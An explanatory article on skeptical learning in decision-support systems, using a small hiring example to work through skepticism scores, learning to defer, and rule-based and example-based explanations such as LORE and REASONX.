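# Explaining a learning model's suggestions to a decision-maker with counter-exemplars, decision rules and model overviews

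## How a model learns from a person's decisions and questions them

Organisations make the same kinds of decisions repeatedly, such as whom to interview, which loans to grant and which forum posts to take down. A decision-support system helps a person make these decisions but leaves the final choice to them. In one family of such systems, the person labels cases one at a time, for example as Hire or Reject, while a machine-learning model trains on the labels as they arrive. After enough cases, the model can predict how the person usually decides. If a new decision departs from that pattern, the system can alert the person before storing it.

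People who label hundreds of cases make mistakes. They lose concentration, misread questions or apply different standards from one month to the next, and a model trained on these mistakes reproduces them. The usual remedies are to choose a model that tolerates some wrong labels or to discard records that look odd. In what researchers call skeptical learning, the model instead asks the person about an odd record, which can recover the correct label, whereas discarding the record at best removes an error. Bontempelli, Teso and colleagues (2020) explain the method in *Learning in the Wild with Incremental Skeptical Gaussian Processes* and trace it to a 2019 paper by Zeni and colleagues.

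An objection from the model isn't very useful without an explanation, though. A recruiter who rejects an applicant and then learns that the model predicts Hire still doesn't know whether she or the model is mistaken. An explanation gives her something to check, such as an earlier applicant with nearly the same profile whom she hired.

A case in such a system can have up to three labels. The user's label, u, is the person's provisional decision. The model's label, m, is the model's suggestion. The final label, y, is the decision that the system stores and the model trains on.

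### A small hiring record

Suppose a recruiter has already made a decision about each of twelve applicants. The system has two facts about each applicant, their years of experience and whether they passed an attitude test.

| Years of experience | Passed the test | Final label (y) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | Reject |
| 2 | no | Reject |
| 3 | yes | Reject |
| 4 | no | Reject |
| 5 | yes | Reject |
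| 6 | yes | Hire |
| 7 | no | Reject |
| 7 | yes | Hire |
| 8 | yes | Hire |
| 9 | no | Reject |
| 10 | yes | Hire |
| 12 | yes | Hire |

A decision tree is a model that labels a case using a sequence of questions. To fit one, an algorithm tries each possible question and keeps the one that best separates the labels. On these twelve records, the best first question is whether the applicant has more than 5 years of experience. All five applicants with 5 years or less are Rejects. Of the seven with more, the two who failed the test are Rejects and the five who passed are Hires. So the fitted tree labels applicants as Hires if they have more than 5 years of experience and passed the test, and as Rejects otherwise.

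A new applicant, labeled 9y, has nine years of experience and passed the test. The recruiter enters Reject, but the tree predicts Hire.

### One round in Frank

*A Frank System for Co-Evolutionary Hybrid Decision-Making* (Mazzoni, Guidotti and Malizia, 2025) describes a system that handles this kind of disagreement. Frank helps a user label the records of an unlabelled dataset. Its model is an interpretable decision tree that updates incrementally, so it learns from each new record without training again on all the old ones.

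1. The user labels the record. For 9y, u is Reject.
2. The model predicts a label for the same record, without using u. Here m is Hire.
3. The system checks u against any rule that a supervisor has laid down.
4. The system checks u against the labels of similar past records.
5. The system runs the skepticism check. If u and m differ and the model's case for m is strong enough, it shows the user m and asks whether to change the label.
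6. The user may ask for an explanation of m.
7. The user accepts m or keeps u, and the system stores the result as y.
8. The model updates on the record and y.

The order of the checks matters because they rest on different authority. A supervisor's rule comes from outside the loop. For example, a company might refuse to hire anyone without a required licence, and neither a recruiter's preference nor any amount of training data can override that rule.

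The comparison with similar records concerns the user's own consistency. If two applicants match on everything relevant and the recruiter hired one of them, rejecting the other needs sorting out, whatever the model predicts. How often this check fires depends heavily on what counts as similar. A loose definition would pair 9y with the hired applicants who have eight and ten years of experience and would catch the recruiter's Reject right away. In the hiring example a match requires the same years and the same test result, so 9y has no match and the case moves on. (The applicant with nine years in the table failed the test.)

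The skepticism check comes last. It is the only check that the user can overrule, and the only one for which Frank explains the model's suggestion. The explanations matter here because a user who is free to refuse a suggestion needs reasons to accept it, whereas a supervisor's rule applies without any evidence from the model. Frank also runs a group-fairness check at intervals, rather than in every round, to look for differences between groups of applicants in the accumulated decisions.

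The system questions only a few of the user's decisions. If u and m agree, or if they differ but the model's case is weak, it stores u as y without asking. The model trains on every decision, whether or not the system questioned it.

### The skepticism score

Frank decides whether to object by comparing the case for m with the case for u:

score = (confidence in m × model's track record on m) − (confidence in u × user's track record on u)

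Both confidences are the probabilities that the model assigns to the two labels for the current case. If the problem has only two labels, they add up to 1. The model's track record on m is the share of its past predictions of m in which y turned out to be m. The user's track record on u is the share of their past choices of u in which y turned out to be u. Each label has its own track record, so a recruiter who never reverses a Reject but sometimes withdraws a Hire has a different record for each.

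For 9y, the tree reaches its Hire branch, which holds five past records, all Hires. Taken at face value that is a probability of 1. Five records are thin grounds for certainty, however, and a common correction, Laplace smoothing, adds one imaginary record of each label before dividing. That gives 6 out of 7, or 0.86, for Hire and 0.14 for Reject. Suppose the model's track record on Hire is 0.7 and the recruiter's track record on Reject is 0.9. Then:

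0.86 × 0.7 − 0.14 × 0.9 = 0.602 − 0.126 = 0.476

The score is about 0.48, above Frank's threshold of 0.05, so the system challenges the recruiter. Her record is better than the model's, but the tree's high confidence in Hire in this case outweighs that advantage.

At the very start things look different. Frank sets the user's track record to 1 and the model's to 0, and with the same confidences the score becomes:

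0.86 × 0 − 0.14 × 1 = −0.14

The system doesn't object, and it can't while the model's record on m is 0, because the positive half of the formula is then 0. The record grows whenever the model predicts Hire and the user independently says Hire, which counts as a correct prediction, so the model has to agree with the user many times before the system can object.

Skeptical learning uses the model's track record because, as *Bridging the Gap in Hybrid Decision-Making Systems* (Mazzoni, Pellungrini and Guidotti, 2024) explains, a model can report a high probability for a label in a region where it has hardly any data. The system would ideally use the model's epistemic uncertainty, the part of its uncertainty that comes from ignorance and shrinks as consistent data accumulates. Few types of model report that quantity, so skeptical learning uses past accuracy as a rough substitute. A record of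 0.7 on Hire averages over all the applicants for whom the model ever predicted Hire, and the model may be excellent on most of them but useless on applicants like the current one.

Some consequences of the formula are easy to miss when building such a system.

The threshold of 0.05 is easy to exceed once the model has some history. If both track records equal 0.9, the score is 0.9 times the gap between the two confidences. It passes 0.05 when the model puts about 53% on its own label, so nearly every disagreement produces a challenge. A weaker track record for the model limits challenges much more. With confidences of 0.6 for the model and 0.4 for the user, and track records of 0.6 and 0.9 respectively, the score is zero and the system doesn't challenge the user. The threshold is probably the first setting to look at for reducing interruptions.

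Smoothing also keeps the recruiter's reliability in the score. Without smoothing, the tree's confidence for 9y is 1 in Hire and 0 in Reject, so the user's half of the formula is 0 × 0.9 and the score is 0.7. The system would challenge her whether her record was perfect or terrible. A tree that keeps splitting until every branch is pure will produce this result all the time.

The model's track record compares its predictions with y, which the user controls at the skepticism check. A high record therefore shows that the model has been consistent with this user, not that it has been right about the applicants. If the recruiter has always undervalued people who changed careers, a model that copies her will build up an excellent record, and the skepticism check will challenge the occasional decision that breaks with her habit. Her own record falls only when y ends up different from u, so it stays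 high if she refuses every challenge, whether or not her decisions are right.

Refusals feed back into the model. Suppose the recruiter turns down the suggestion and stores Reject for 9y. If the tree keeps its shape, its Hire branch now holds five Hires and one Reject, and the smoothed confidences move to 0.75 and 0.25. With the track records unchanged, an identical applicant the next day would score 0.30, which still triggers a challenge. The score drops to 0.17 after a second refusal and 0.06 after a third, and falls below the threshold only after the fourth. In practice the challenges would stop a little sooner, because the track records would move as well. This persistence is reasonable if the recruiter is making a mistake, but if she knows something about these applicants that the two recorded attributes leave out, she is interrupted four times unnecessarily.

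### What the user can ask to see

When the model suggests "Hire" for an applicant the recruiter has rejected, she can request an explanation in one of three forms. The first shows her similar applicants, either past or artificial. Exemplars are similar applicants that the model also labels "Hire", and counter-exemplars are ones it labels differently. The second form is a local decision rule, which states conditions that the current case meets and the label that follows. Here the rule is IF experience is more than 5 years AND the applicant passed the test THEN Hire. The third is a global overview, which describes the model's behaviour over all cases. The hiring tree is small, so the overview could show the whole tree.

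Research on interactive systems often distinguishes local explanations, which justify a single decision, from global ones, which summarise the logic of a whole model. *Leveraging explanations in interactive machine learning* (Teso, Alkan and colleagues, 2023) makes this distinction. It also argues that a person who corrects a model needs to understand it, because uninformed feedback wastes the person's effort and can make the model worse. This is especially relevant to the skepticism check, where the recruiter's answer both settles one applicant's case and becomes training data. If she accepts Hire because she is tired of being asked, the model gains a Hire example and a better track record, although nobody really made that decision.

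### Other ways to decide when to object

Frank's formula adapts an older one. The original systems had nothing to do with hiring: they ran on students' phones, asked the students where they were, and learned to recognise the answer from sensor data. Zhang, Zeni and colleagues (2022), in *Skeptical Learning*, describe a mature version. It starts the user's record at 1 and the model's at 0, as Frank does, and computes each record as a running average over a recent window. It challenges the user when

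confidence in m × model's track record on m > θ × user's track record on u

where θ is a threshold that the designer chooses. The model's confidence in u doesn't appear on the right-hand side. For 9y the left side is 0.60. With θ at 0.5 the right side is 0.45 and the system objects; with θ at 0.7 it is 0.63 and the system doesn't. The user's reliability therefore always counts here, even when the model gives her label no chance at all.

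The phone system also changes its behaviour in stages. At first it asks for a label on every input and never challenges the user's answers. Once the model has become confident often enough, the system starts to challenge answers. Later it asks for labels only when the model's confidence is low. When challenged, the user can keep the first answer, accept the model's, or give a third one. The system always treats the latest answer as correct, because the design assumes a cooperative user who is sometimes careless. Zhang and colleagues mention that the system could support its challenges with counter-examples, but they leave this to future research.

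The model goes through a long initial period in which it cannot question the user's labels, so any wrong ones go into the training data unchecked. *Interactive Label Cleaning with Example-based Explanations* (2021) reports experiments in which these accumulated errors hurt the model's performance. By the time the system can question the user, it may already have learned some of the user's early mistakes.

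Overconfidence causes trouble from the other direction. The early phone systems used random forests, which combine many decision trees, and Bontempelli and Teso's group found that these forests report high confidence even far from any training record. An overconfident model may never ask about unfamiliar cases, and it may go on challenging a user who has been right every time. Bontempelli and colleagues replaced the forest with a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows automatically with distance from the data. When u and m differ, their system challenges the user with probability

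Φ(gap ÷ σ)

where the gap is the difference between the model's average scores for m and u, σ is its uncertainty about the case, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. A gap of 1 with σ at 0.5 gives a 98% chance of a challenge. With the same gap and σ at 2, as might happen with an unusual case, the chance drops to 69%. It can never drop below 50%, because m is by definition the label with the higher score. So the method tempers its objections in unfamiliar territory but still makes a good many of them. In simulations where the artificial user gave wrong labels 10% or 40% of the time, it held up at both noise levels, while the forest version could fail completely.

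The simplest test is the margin, which is the model's highest probability for any label minus its probability for u, as in *Efficient and Reliable Probabilistic Interactive Learning with Structured Outputs* (2022). For 9y that is 0.86 − 0.14 = 0.72. The calculation ignores who has been right before, so the margin would be just as large on the first day as on the hundredth. This is fine if the model's probabilities are trustworthy from the outset. A small tree's probabilities aren't, so a designer who uses the margin will want another way to make the system hold back early on.

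Even the track record can be implemented in different ways. BRIDGET, the system that Mazzoni, Pellungrini and Guidotti propose, borrows the skepticism score, and their paper describes the record in words much as Frank computes it. But the paper's formula divides the number of correct predictions of a label by the number of all past records. If the model had predicted all twelve applicants in the table correctly, its record on Hire would be 5 out of 5 under Frank's definition and 5 out of 12 under that formula. The formula penalises any rare label, so a system that follows it will seldom challenge a decision in favour of one.

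### A trial with real users

Most tests of skeptical learning use simulated users, but in *Help the machine to help you*, Bontempelli, Busso and colleagues (2025) tested the Gaussian-process version on the phones of students at the University of Trento for four weeks. Of the 77 students who installed the app, 58 supplied sensor data and answers. In the first week, the app asked for the student's location every 30 minutes and accepted every answer. In the second and third weeks, it also sent challenges asking whether the model's label for a particular time was correct. The researchers sent the challenges in one batch at 7 pm to avoid interrupting students throughout the day.

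On most days, students left more than half of the challenges unanswered. When they did answer, they accepted the model's label 25% of the time, confirmed their original label about 60% of the time, and gave a new label the remaining 15%. On average, the model performed the same as a variant that never challenged anyone.

This result is discouraging for the method, but it needs careful interpretation. The study was short, and the students seem to have been fairly reliable in reporting where they had been. Earlier work by the same group had suggested that skeptical learning helps most with inattentive users and does little for reliable ones. Many sensor readings were missing, which weakened the model. The comparison also treated the students' own labels as correct, so a student who defended a wrong answer would have counted as a success for the variant that never challenged an answer. The researchers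 say some students may have rejected the challenges out of frustration.

The challenges in Trento gave a time and a label but no reason for the disagreement, so it is unclear whether reasons would have changed the answers. Reasons might not add much when people only have to remember where they were at eleven in the morning, but they plausibly matter more when a recruiter judges an applicant, since the recruiter can't just recall the right answer. Mazzoni, Guidotti and Malizia tested Frank with simulated users of varying expertise, so the effect of explanations on real users remains unsettled.

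### Learning to defer

In skeptical learning, the person decides and the machine can interrupt, whereas in learning to defer, the machine decides most cases itself and passes the hard ones to a human expert. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits Madras and colleagues with introducing learning to defer. Its distinctive feature is that the cost function, which training tries to minimise, includes the expert's decisions. The system therefore learns both how to label cases and when the expert is likely to do better than the model.

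In the hiring example, the tree would predict Hire for 9y with 86% confidence, then have to decide whether to defer to the recruiter. If she gets such applicants right 95% of the time, deferring gains 9 percentage points of accuracy. This is worthwhile if the gain outweighs the burden on her time, measured on the same scale. It might on a quiet morning, but probably not when she has forty files on her desk. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) makes the general point that experts have limited capacity, so the burden of deferring changes with the state of the queue. A system that only compared the model's confidence with a fixed cut-off would ignore both the expert's skill and her workload.

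The two approaches also train differently. In skeptical learning, the model keeps updating, with the user's final decision treated as the truth. According to Mazzoni and colleagues, learning to defer normally trains on a fixed dataset and yields a fixed model, and it needs one set of targets for classifying cases and another for deciding whom to ask. Skeptical learning needs a person who labels every case anyway, while learning to defer suits work with too many cases for a person to see them all. *AI, Meet Human*, a survey by Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues (2024), uses one such task, moderating an online forum, as its running example.

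When a model defers some cases to an expert, the expert never sees the cases it keeps. In *Towards synergistic Human-AI collaboration in Hybrid Decision-Making Systems*, Punzi, Setzu and colleagues object that only the machine can initiate a deferral, that the human has to accept the remaining predictions blindly, and that the machine takes in no feedback from the human during the decision. If the tree wrongly hires 9y with enough confidence, the recruiter has no chance to object. Under skeptical learning, she would see the same error as a suggestion that she can refuse, with an explanation if she wants one. BRIDGET switches between deferral and skeptical learning as the model's record changes.

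Letting only one party decide each case has another drawback. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives a small medical example with four possible outcomes. The model receives a measurement derived from vital signs, which narrows the outcomes to two, so it is right half the time. The patient's oral history would settle which of the two is right, but only the human expert can collect it. A model given both pieces of information would be right every time, but a system that only chooses who decides never combines them. Skeptical learning at least brings both views to the same person. The recruiter who met the applicant has information that the tree lacks, and she sees the tree's suggestion before she settles on y. Whether she combines the two depends a good deal on what she can learn from the explanation about where the suggestion came from.

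## Explaining one suggestion with a decision rule

For applicant 9y, whom the recruiter rejected, the local decision rule behind the model's suggestion is:

IF experience is more than 5 years AND the applicant passed the test THEN Hire

How far the decision-maker can rely on a rule depends on how the system produced it. If the model is a decision tree, the system reads the rule directly from the tree. A neural network or a large random forest has no single path to read, so the system fits a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the original, and takes the rule from that. A rule from a surrogate is therefore an estimate, though on screen it looks identical to an exact rule from a decision tree.

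### Reading the rule off a tree

The system builds the rule by joining the two answers on 9y's path through the hiring tree, more than 5 years of experience and then a pass. Frank works this way, and the hiring rule is a lightly reworded example from *A Frank System for Co-Evolutionary Hybrid Decision-Making*. The system doesn't need to estimate anything, because this tree gives Hire to every applicant who meets both conditions.

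The same tree also supplies counterfactual rules, which lead to a different label. Two of its branches end in Reject:

- IF experience is 5 years or less THEN Reject
- IF experience is more than 5 years AND the applicant failed the test THEN Reject

9y breaks one condition of each. These rules are especially useful in skeptical learning because they lead to the label that the recruiter chose, so she can see what would have to be different for the model to suggest that label too. If she misread the test result, she can find the mistake by reading the second rule. With three or more labels, such as Hire, Reject and Second interview, some counterfactual rules lead to a label that nobody proposed, so the system should probably show only those that lead to u.

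An exact rule can still be odd, because it depends on the order of the tree's questions. For an applicant with three years of experience who failed the test, the tree stops after the first question, so the rule is IF experience is 5 years or less THEN Reject. This leaves out the failed test, which would have been enough by itself for a rejection. A tree that checks the test result first can give every possible applicant the same label as the original tree, but its rule for this person is IF the applicant failed the test THEN Reject. For someone with three years of experience who passed, its rule is IF the applicant passed the test AND experience is 5 years or less THEN Reject, which makes passing look like a reason for rejection.

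One remedy is to look for what logicians call a sufficient reason, which *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) describes as a minimal set of the case's values that fixes the label whatever the other values are. For the three-year applicant who passed, the three years are sufficient, so the explanation can omit the test result. A builder with a small tree can get most of the benefit by deleting each condition in turn and checking whether the rest still guarantee the label.

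### Fitting a surrogate around one case

Suppose an opaque model replaces the hiring tree and gives the same labels. The system can send the model any applicant, real or invented, and get a label, but it has no access to how the model computes that label. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) proposed a method called LORE for this situation. LORE relies on the idea that a model's behaviour may be complicated overall but simple near one case.

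1. LORE generates neighbours of the case with a genetic algorithm. It starts with identical copies of 9y, swaps values between pairs of them, replaces some values with random ones and keeps the fittest results, for ten generations. It does this twice, once to find neighbours that the model labels Hire and once to find neighbours that it labels Reject.
2. The model labels all the neighbours, about 1,000 in the original experiments.
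3. LORE fits a decision tree to the neighbours and the model's labels. This tree is the surrogate.
4. The path that 9y follows through the surrogate becomes the local decision rule.
5. LORE collects every path that leads to the other label, counts how many conditions of each path 9y breaks, and keeps the paths with the lowest count as counterfactual rules.

The fitness score in the first step decides which neighbours survive:

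fitness = (1 if the model gives the wanted label) + (1 − distance from the case) − (1 if identical to the case)

Distance here is the average of the difference in years and the difference in test result, and runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the 11 years between the least and most experienced applicants in the table count as a difference of 1. In the search for Rejects, an invented applicant with five years who passed is (4/11 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.18 away from 9y and scores 1.82. One with nine years who failed is 0.5 away and scores 1.50. One with ten years who passed is very close but scores only 0.95, because the model labels that applicant Hire. A neighbour with the right label always scores at least 1, which is more than any neighbour with the wrong label can score. The search therefore gathers cases just across the boundary between Hire and Reject, where data helps the surrogate most, whereas plain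 random sampling around 9y might return hardly any Rejects.

LORE outputs a pair, ⟨p → m, Φ⟩, where p is a set of conditions that the case meets, m is the model's label for the case, and Φ is the set of counterfactual rules. Each rule must be consistent with the surrogate, meaning that the surrogate gives the rule's label to every case that meets the rule's conditions. The definition does not require this of the model itself.

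In the hiring example, LORE would keep both counterfactual rules, since each breaks one condition. In the paper's loan example, a bank refuses a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800, and four paths in the surrogate lead to approval. LORE keeps the path that requires an income above 900 and the one that requires a different job, because each breaks one condition. It drops the other two because they require the clerk to be over 25 and to change something else as well. LORE counts the broken conditions but ignores the size of each change, so for 9y, having four fewer years of experience counts the same as failing a test.

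### How faithful the first version was

Guidotti, Pedreschi and their co-authors tried LORE on three public datasets about income, credit and reoffending, with random forests, neural networks and support vector machines as the opaque models. They measured fidelity in several places, and the results differ a lot:

| Where they compared surrogate and model | Agreement |
|---|---|
| On the generated neighbours | 0.993 |
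| On the case being explained | 0.962 |
| On neighbours covered by the local decision rule | 0.959 |
| On neighbours covered by the counterfactual rules | 0.756 |
| On a new case built from a counterfactual rule | 0.588 |

The top figure makes the surrogate look better than it is, because the surrogate had trained on those same neighbours. The second means that in about 4% of cases LORE explained a label that the model hadn't given. The last is the most worrying for a decision-maker, because about four times in ten the model didn't give the new case the label that the rule predicted. LORE builds the new case by moving each value that breaks the rule just past the rule's limit, so the case lies right beside the surrogate's boundary, where a small error in the boundary's position is enough to flip the label. LORE still did better on this measure than the four other ways of generating neighbours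 in the paper, which scored between 0.349 and 0.501.

The neighbours are partly random, so a second run can produce a different rule. Guidotti and colleagues ran LORE ten times on each case and used the Jaccard coefficient to compare the attributes in the ten rules. The coefficient is the number of attributes that two rules share divided by the number that appear in either. With neural networks and support vector machines, the averages ranged from 0.69 to 0.87. On the same models, the averages for Anchor, an earlier method that adds conditions to a rule until its estimated precision passes a threshold, ranged from 0.32 to 0.79. The coefficient ignores cut-offs, so it would count a rule with "more than 5 years" and one with "more than 8 years" as identical, although they treat an applicant with seven years differently.

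### Making surrogate rules more stable

Four years later, most of the same group published a successor, LORE_sa, in *Stable and actionable explanations of black-box models through factual and counterfactual rules* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2022). LORE_sa generates five neighbourhoods instead of one, fits a tree to each and merges the five trees into one. The merged tree gives every case the label that the five trees would give it together, so quirks of a single random neighbourhood have less influence on the final rule. Guidotti and colleagues report a large improvement in stability over the original.

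LORE_sa also addresses some fidelity problems. If the merged tree gives the case being explained a different label than the model does, the algorithm starts again, which happened in 0.4% of cases. When it builds a new case from a counterfactual rule, it runs the model on that case and withholds it if the model's label doesn't match the rule's. The rule can still be unfaithful to the model elsewhere in the region it covers.

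The paper measures instability in two ways. The first is the largest difference between explanations over five runs of the method on the same case. The second compares the case with its five nearest neighbours and divides the difference between their explanations by the distance between the cases. This second measure can be high even when the rules are exact. In the hiring tree, the rule for an applicant with five years' experience uses only experience, while the rule for one with six years who passed the test uses both experience and the test. Instability is high here because the applicants are close together but their rules use different attributes. This measure is useful for comparing methods over many cases, but a poor way to judge a single rule.

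A rule isn't necessarily the right one just because an explainer returns it on every run. *CFIRE (2025)* points out that different local explainers can explain the same prediction differently, and that none of the methods it discusses performs best on every model and dataset. Two explainers could therefore each be stable and still disagree with each other.

### Adding what the user knows

Some counterfactual rules are useless because they describe impossible changes. LORE_sa accepts a list of constraints, such as "sex can't change" or "age can't decrease", and discards the counterfactual rules that violate them. REASONX, a tool from State, Ruggieri and Turini, also lets the user add and withdraw conditions during a dialogue.

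REASONX turns each path through a tree, along with the user's own knowledge, into linear constraints (equalities and inequalities such as "experience > 5"). A solver then looks for combinations that can all hold at once. For 9y, the recruiter asks for a second applicant whom the tree would reject, and REASONX returns the two counterfactual rules above. If she then requires the second applicant to have at least as much experience as 9y, the rule about 5 years or less drops out, and the other narrows to nine years or more and a failed test. If she also requires that the applicant passed the test, REASONX finds no solution, so she learns that the tree would never reject an applicant who passed and has at least nine years of experience.

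The constraints can fix a value, let it change in only one direction or tie it to another value. The user can also leave a value open and ask about a range of people. *Reason to explain* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2023) illustrates this with a fictional customer whose credit application was rejected. One suggestion is that she would get credit if she were ten years older. She finds this strange and asks about applicants aged 35 or under with her profile. The tool shows that the model always rejects them, and she begins to suspect age bias.

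That dialogue shows why the constraints in a skeptical-learning system should be chosen carefully. Research on counterfactual rules is often meant to help the affected person, who wants to know what to change. The LORE_sa paper notes that a rule involving a prisoner's race is no use to the prisoner but may matter to a judge who is checking the system's suggestion. Like the judge, the recruiter is checking a suggestion. If the system hides every counterfactual rule about age or sex because nobody can act on it, she loses a sign that the model has learned to discriminate, perhaps from her own earlier decisions.

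REASONX works on a decision tree, so its answers are exact only when that tree is the model itself. When the tree is a surrogate, the 2026 version estimates the fidelity of each counterfactual rule. It draws 10,000 random points from the region the rule covers, runs the model on them and reports the share that receive the rule's label. The estimate has to be repeated after the user adds a constraint, because a rule that is right for 95% of a region may be wrong for most of the small part that remains. State and colleagues acknowledge that the sampling ignores relationships between attributes. In a hiring system, some of the points might represent 20-year-olds with 15 years of experience. Fidelity can also be estimated only if the rule fixes every categorical attribute and bounds every continuous one.

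The way neighbours are generated can distort the rule. In their experiments, State and colleagues varied the continuous attributes and kept the categorical ones fixed. Around 9y, that procedure would generate applicants with different amounts of experience, all of whom passed the test. The surrogate would learn IF experience is more than 5 years THEN Hire, and it would match the model's output on every neighbour. The rule would omit the test because the procedure never varied it, so a recruiter with doubts about the test result would not see that it mattered.

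### What a faithful rule leaves out

A rule can match the model perfectly and still rest on very little evidence. Five past applicants support the Hire rule, but it would read the same if 500 did. Suppose the recruiter hires only 55% of applicants with more than 5 years and a pass. She would still hire five in a row about one time in twenty, since 0.55⁵ is 0.05. For 500 hires in a row to be equally likely, her true rate would have to be about 99.4%. The five applicants are even weaker evidence than this calculation suggests, because the tree-fitting algorithm chose the cut-off to separate Hires from Rejects.

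A confidence figure beside a rule helps only partly, because it doesn't show how many cases the rule covers. *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems (2018)* proposed that rules should carry statistical measures of confidence, and REASONX prints one. In the 2023 paper, State and colleagues used REASONX to explain why a tree predicted an income of at most $50,000 for a 19-year-old. One counterfactual rule, with a confidence of 1.0, required a capital gain above 5,119 and at most 5,316.5. Few people probably fell in that narrow range, but the printed rule gave no count. The newer version of REASONX also reports coverage, the estimated share of cases that meet a rule's conditions.

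The meaning of the percentage also depends on where the rule comes from. It estimates how often the rule matches the stored label if the rule comes from the model's own tree, and how often it matches the model's label if the rule comes from a surrogate. A recruiter who sees "97%" beside a surrogate rule is likely to read it as the chance that Hire is correct, but it only measures how well the surrogate imitates the model.

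Rules can also apply to cases outside the range of the data. The hiring rule has no upper limit, so it covers an applicant with 30 years of experience, although no past applicant had more than 12. The explanation is faithful, since the tree would suggest Hire, but no past decision about a similar applicant supports that suggestion. The cut-off has the same problem on a smaller scale. Any value between 5 and 6 years separates the twelve records equally well, so the suggestion for someone with five and a half years depends on where the algorithm happened to place the cut-off. Showing the observed range beside the rule ("past hires: 6 to 12 years") would be a simple way to reveal both problems.

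A surrogate can make weak evidence look strong. LORE may fit its tree to 1,000 neighbours, but it generates all of them and the model labels them. They are evidence about the model's behaviour and add no information about the recruiter's past decisions.

### Checks to run before showing a rule

Four checks catch most of these problems. For the hiring tree's own rule they are easy to calculate:

| Check | What to calculate | Result for 9y |
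|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Share of cases covered by the rule to which the model gives m | 100%, because the rule is the model's own path |
| Coverage | Share of past records that meet the conditions | 5 of 12, or 42% |
| Supporting records | Number of covered records whose final label y is m | 5, with none against |
| Repeatability | Whether another run on the same model gives the same rule | Identical every time |

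When the rule comes from a surrogate, fidelity needs the most work. The surrogate must first agree with the model on the current case. If it doesn't, the rule explains a suggestion the model never made, and the system shouldn't show that rule. LORE_sa starts again when the two disagree. *Explanations Go Linear (2025)* instead borrows the explanation of a similar record that has the same model label and that the surrogate labels correctly. A designer who does this should check that the current case meets the conditions of the borrowed rule.

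The system should then test the rule on fresh neighbours, not on those that trained the surrogate. It can also change a case so that it violates the rule, and check whether the model's label changes. *Unifying VXAI (2025)*, a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes a test that counts how often this happens. Changing 9y's experience to four years, or the pass to a fail, turns Hire into Reject, so both conditions matter. Breaking one condition at a time also reveals conditions that don't affect the label, such as "passed the test" in the earlier rejection rule for a three-year applicant. Changing that applicant's pass to a fail leaves the label at Reject.

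Coverage needs a clear denominator. The 2018 LORE paper divides by the cases awaiting explanation, and the 2022 paper by the generated neighbours. For a recruiter, past records are a more informative denominator. Fidelity tends to rise as coverage falls, because a narrower rule is easier to get right. The rule IF experience is exactly 9 years AND the applicant passed the test THEN Hire is perfectly faithful, but it covers none of the twelve past applicants and gives her no information beyond the suggestion.

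The system should count real cases as supporting records, use their final labels, and show the exceptions too. A recruiter deciding whether to withdraw her Reject should respond differently to "five hired, none rejected" than to "five hired, four rejected."

Testing repeatability takes several runs with different random neighbourhoods. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees (2026)* measures stability this way, producing one explanation for each random neighbourhood of a case. A builder should compare the cut-offs as well as the attributes, and LORE's Jaccard scores show why. Fixing the random seed only hides the variation from the user by making every run identical. If five runs put the cut-off anywhere between 4 and 8 years, the recruiter is better off seeing that range, or the past applicants themselves, than a single number that the next run would change.

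## Showing similar cases with the same and the opposite outcome

The system can also explain a suggestion by showing past applicants instead of a rule. The recruiter rejected 9y but the model suggests Hire, so the system finds applicants similar to 9y and groups them by the model's label. The exemplars, which the model also labels Hire, are 8y and 10y, who passed the test and have eight and ten years of experience. The nearest counter-exemplar, which the model labels Reject, is 5y, who passed the test and has five years of experience. Another possible counter-exemplar is 9n, who has nine years of experience like 9y but failed the test.

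People in medicine and management often defend a decision by pointing to a comparable case, so this kind of explanation is already familiar. Its designers must choose where the cases come from, how to measure similarity, how many cases to show and whose label to print beside them. The recruiter never sees these choices, but any of them can change what she concludes.

### Past records or invented ones

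A past record has a file and a decision attached to it. If the system shows 8y, the recruiter can open the file, remember the interview and check that she hired this person. An invented record has only attribute values and the label the model gives them. It has no correct label, because nobody made a decision about it.

Frank can show either kind of case. In the experiments in *A Frank System for Co-Evolutionary Hybrid Decision-Making*, simulated users who asked for explanations saw five invented exemplars and five invented counter-exemplars, and accepted the suggestion if they agreed with more than half of them. Only simulated users with their own classifier could do this. The others took their answers from the dataset's correct labels, which don't cover invented records, so they got no explanations. Similarly, a real recruiter must form an opinion about a person who doesn't exist before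 she can learn anything about 9y from the example.

Invented records are useful where past ones are scarce or confidential. If privacy rules keep 5y and 9n off the screen, the nearest counter-exemplar is 3y, and the recruiter can't tell whether the model would accept someone with four years or would require seven. A generator could supply an applicant with five years who passed. But because it relies only on patterns in its data, it could also produce an impossible applicant, such as one with nine years of experience in a programming language that is four years old. Past records are probably the better default, with invented ones as a clearly labeled fallback.

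### The distance measure

The distance that LORE uses to score neighbours also works for past applicants, with a test mismatch counting as 1 and a match as 0:

distance = (gap in years ÷ 11 + test mismatch) ÷ 2

| Applicant | Model's label | Calculation | Distance from 9y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8y | Hire | (1/11 + 0) ÷ 2 | 0.05 |
| 10y | Hire | (1/11 + 0) ÷ 2 | 0.05 |
| 5y | Reject | (4/11 + 0) ÷ 2 | 0.18 |
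| 3y | Reject | (6/11 + 0) ÷ 2 | 0.27 |
| 1y | Reject | (8/11 + 0) ÷ 2 | 0.36 |
| 9n | Reject | (0 + 1) ÷ 2 | 0.50 |

Both 5y and 9n differ from 9y in a single feature, but 9n is almost three times as far from 9y as 5y is, and farther than even the applicant with one year of experience. If the system shows the three nearest counter-exemplars, the recruiter sees 5y, 3y and 1y, and will reasonably infer that the suggestion depends only on experience. Nothing on the screen shows that the test result matters just as much in the tree.

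The two features don't have to count equally in hiring. If experience has weight w and the test has weight 1 − w, then 5y is w × 4/11 away and 9n is 1 − w away. The order reverses once w passes 11/15, or about 0.73. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, 5y is 0.29 away and 9n is 0.20 away, so 9n becomes the nearest counter-exemplar. Although the model hasn't changed, the recruiter would now conclude that it suggests Hire because 9y passed the test, whereas before she would have concluded that nine years is enough and five isn't.

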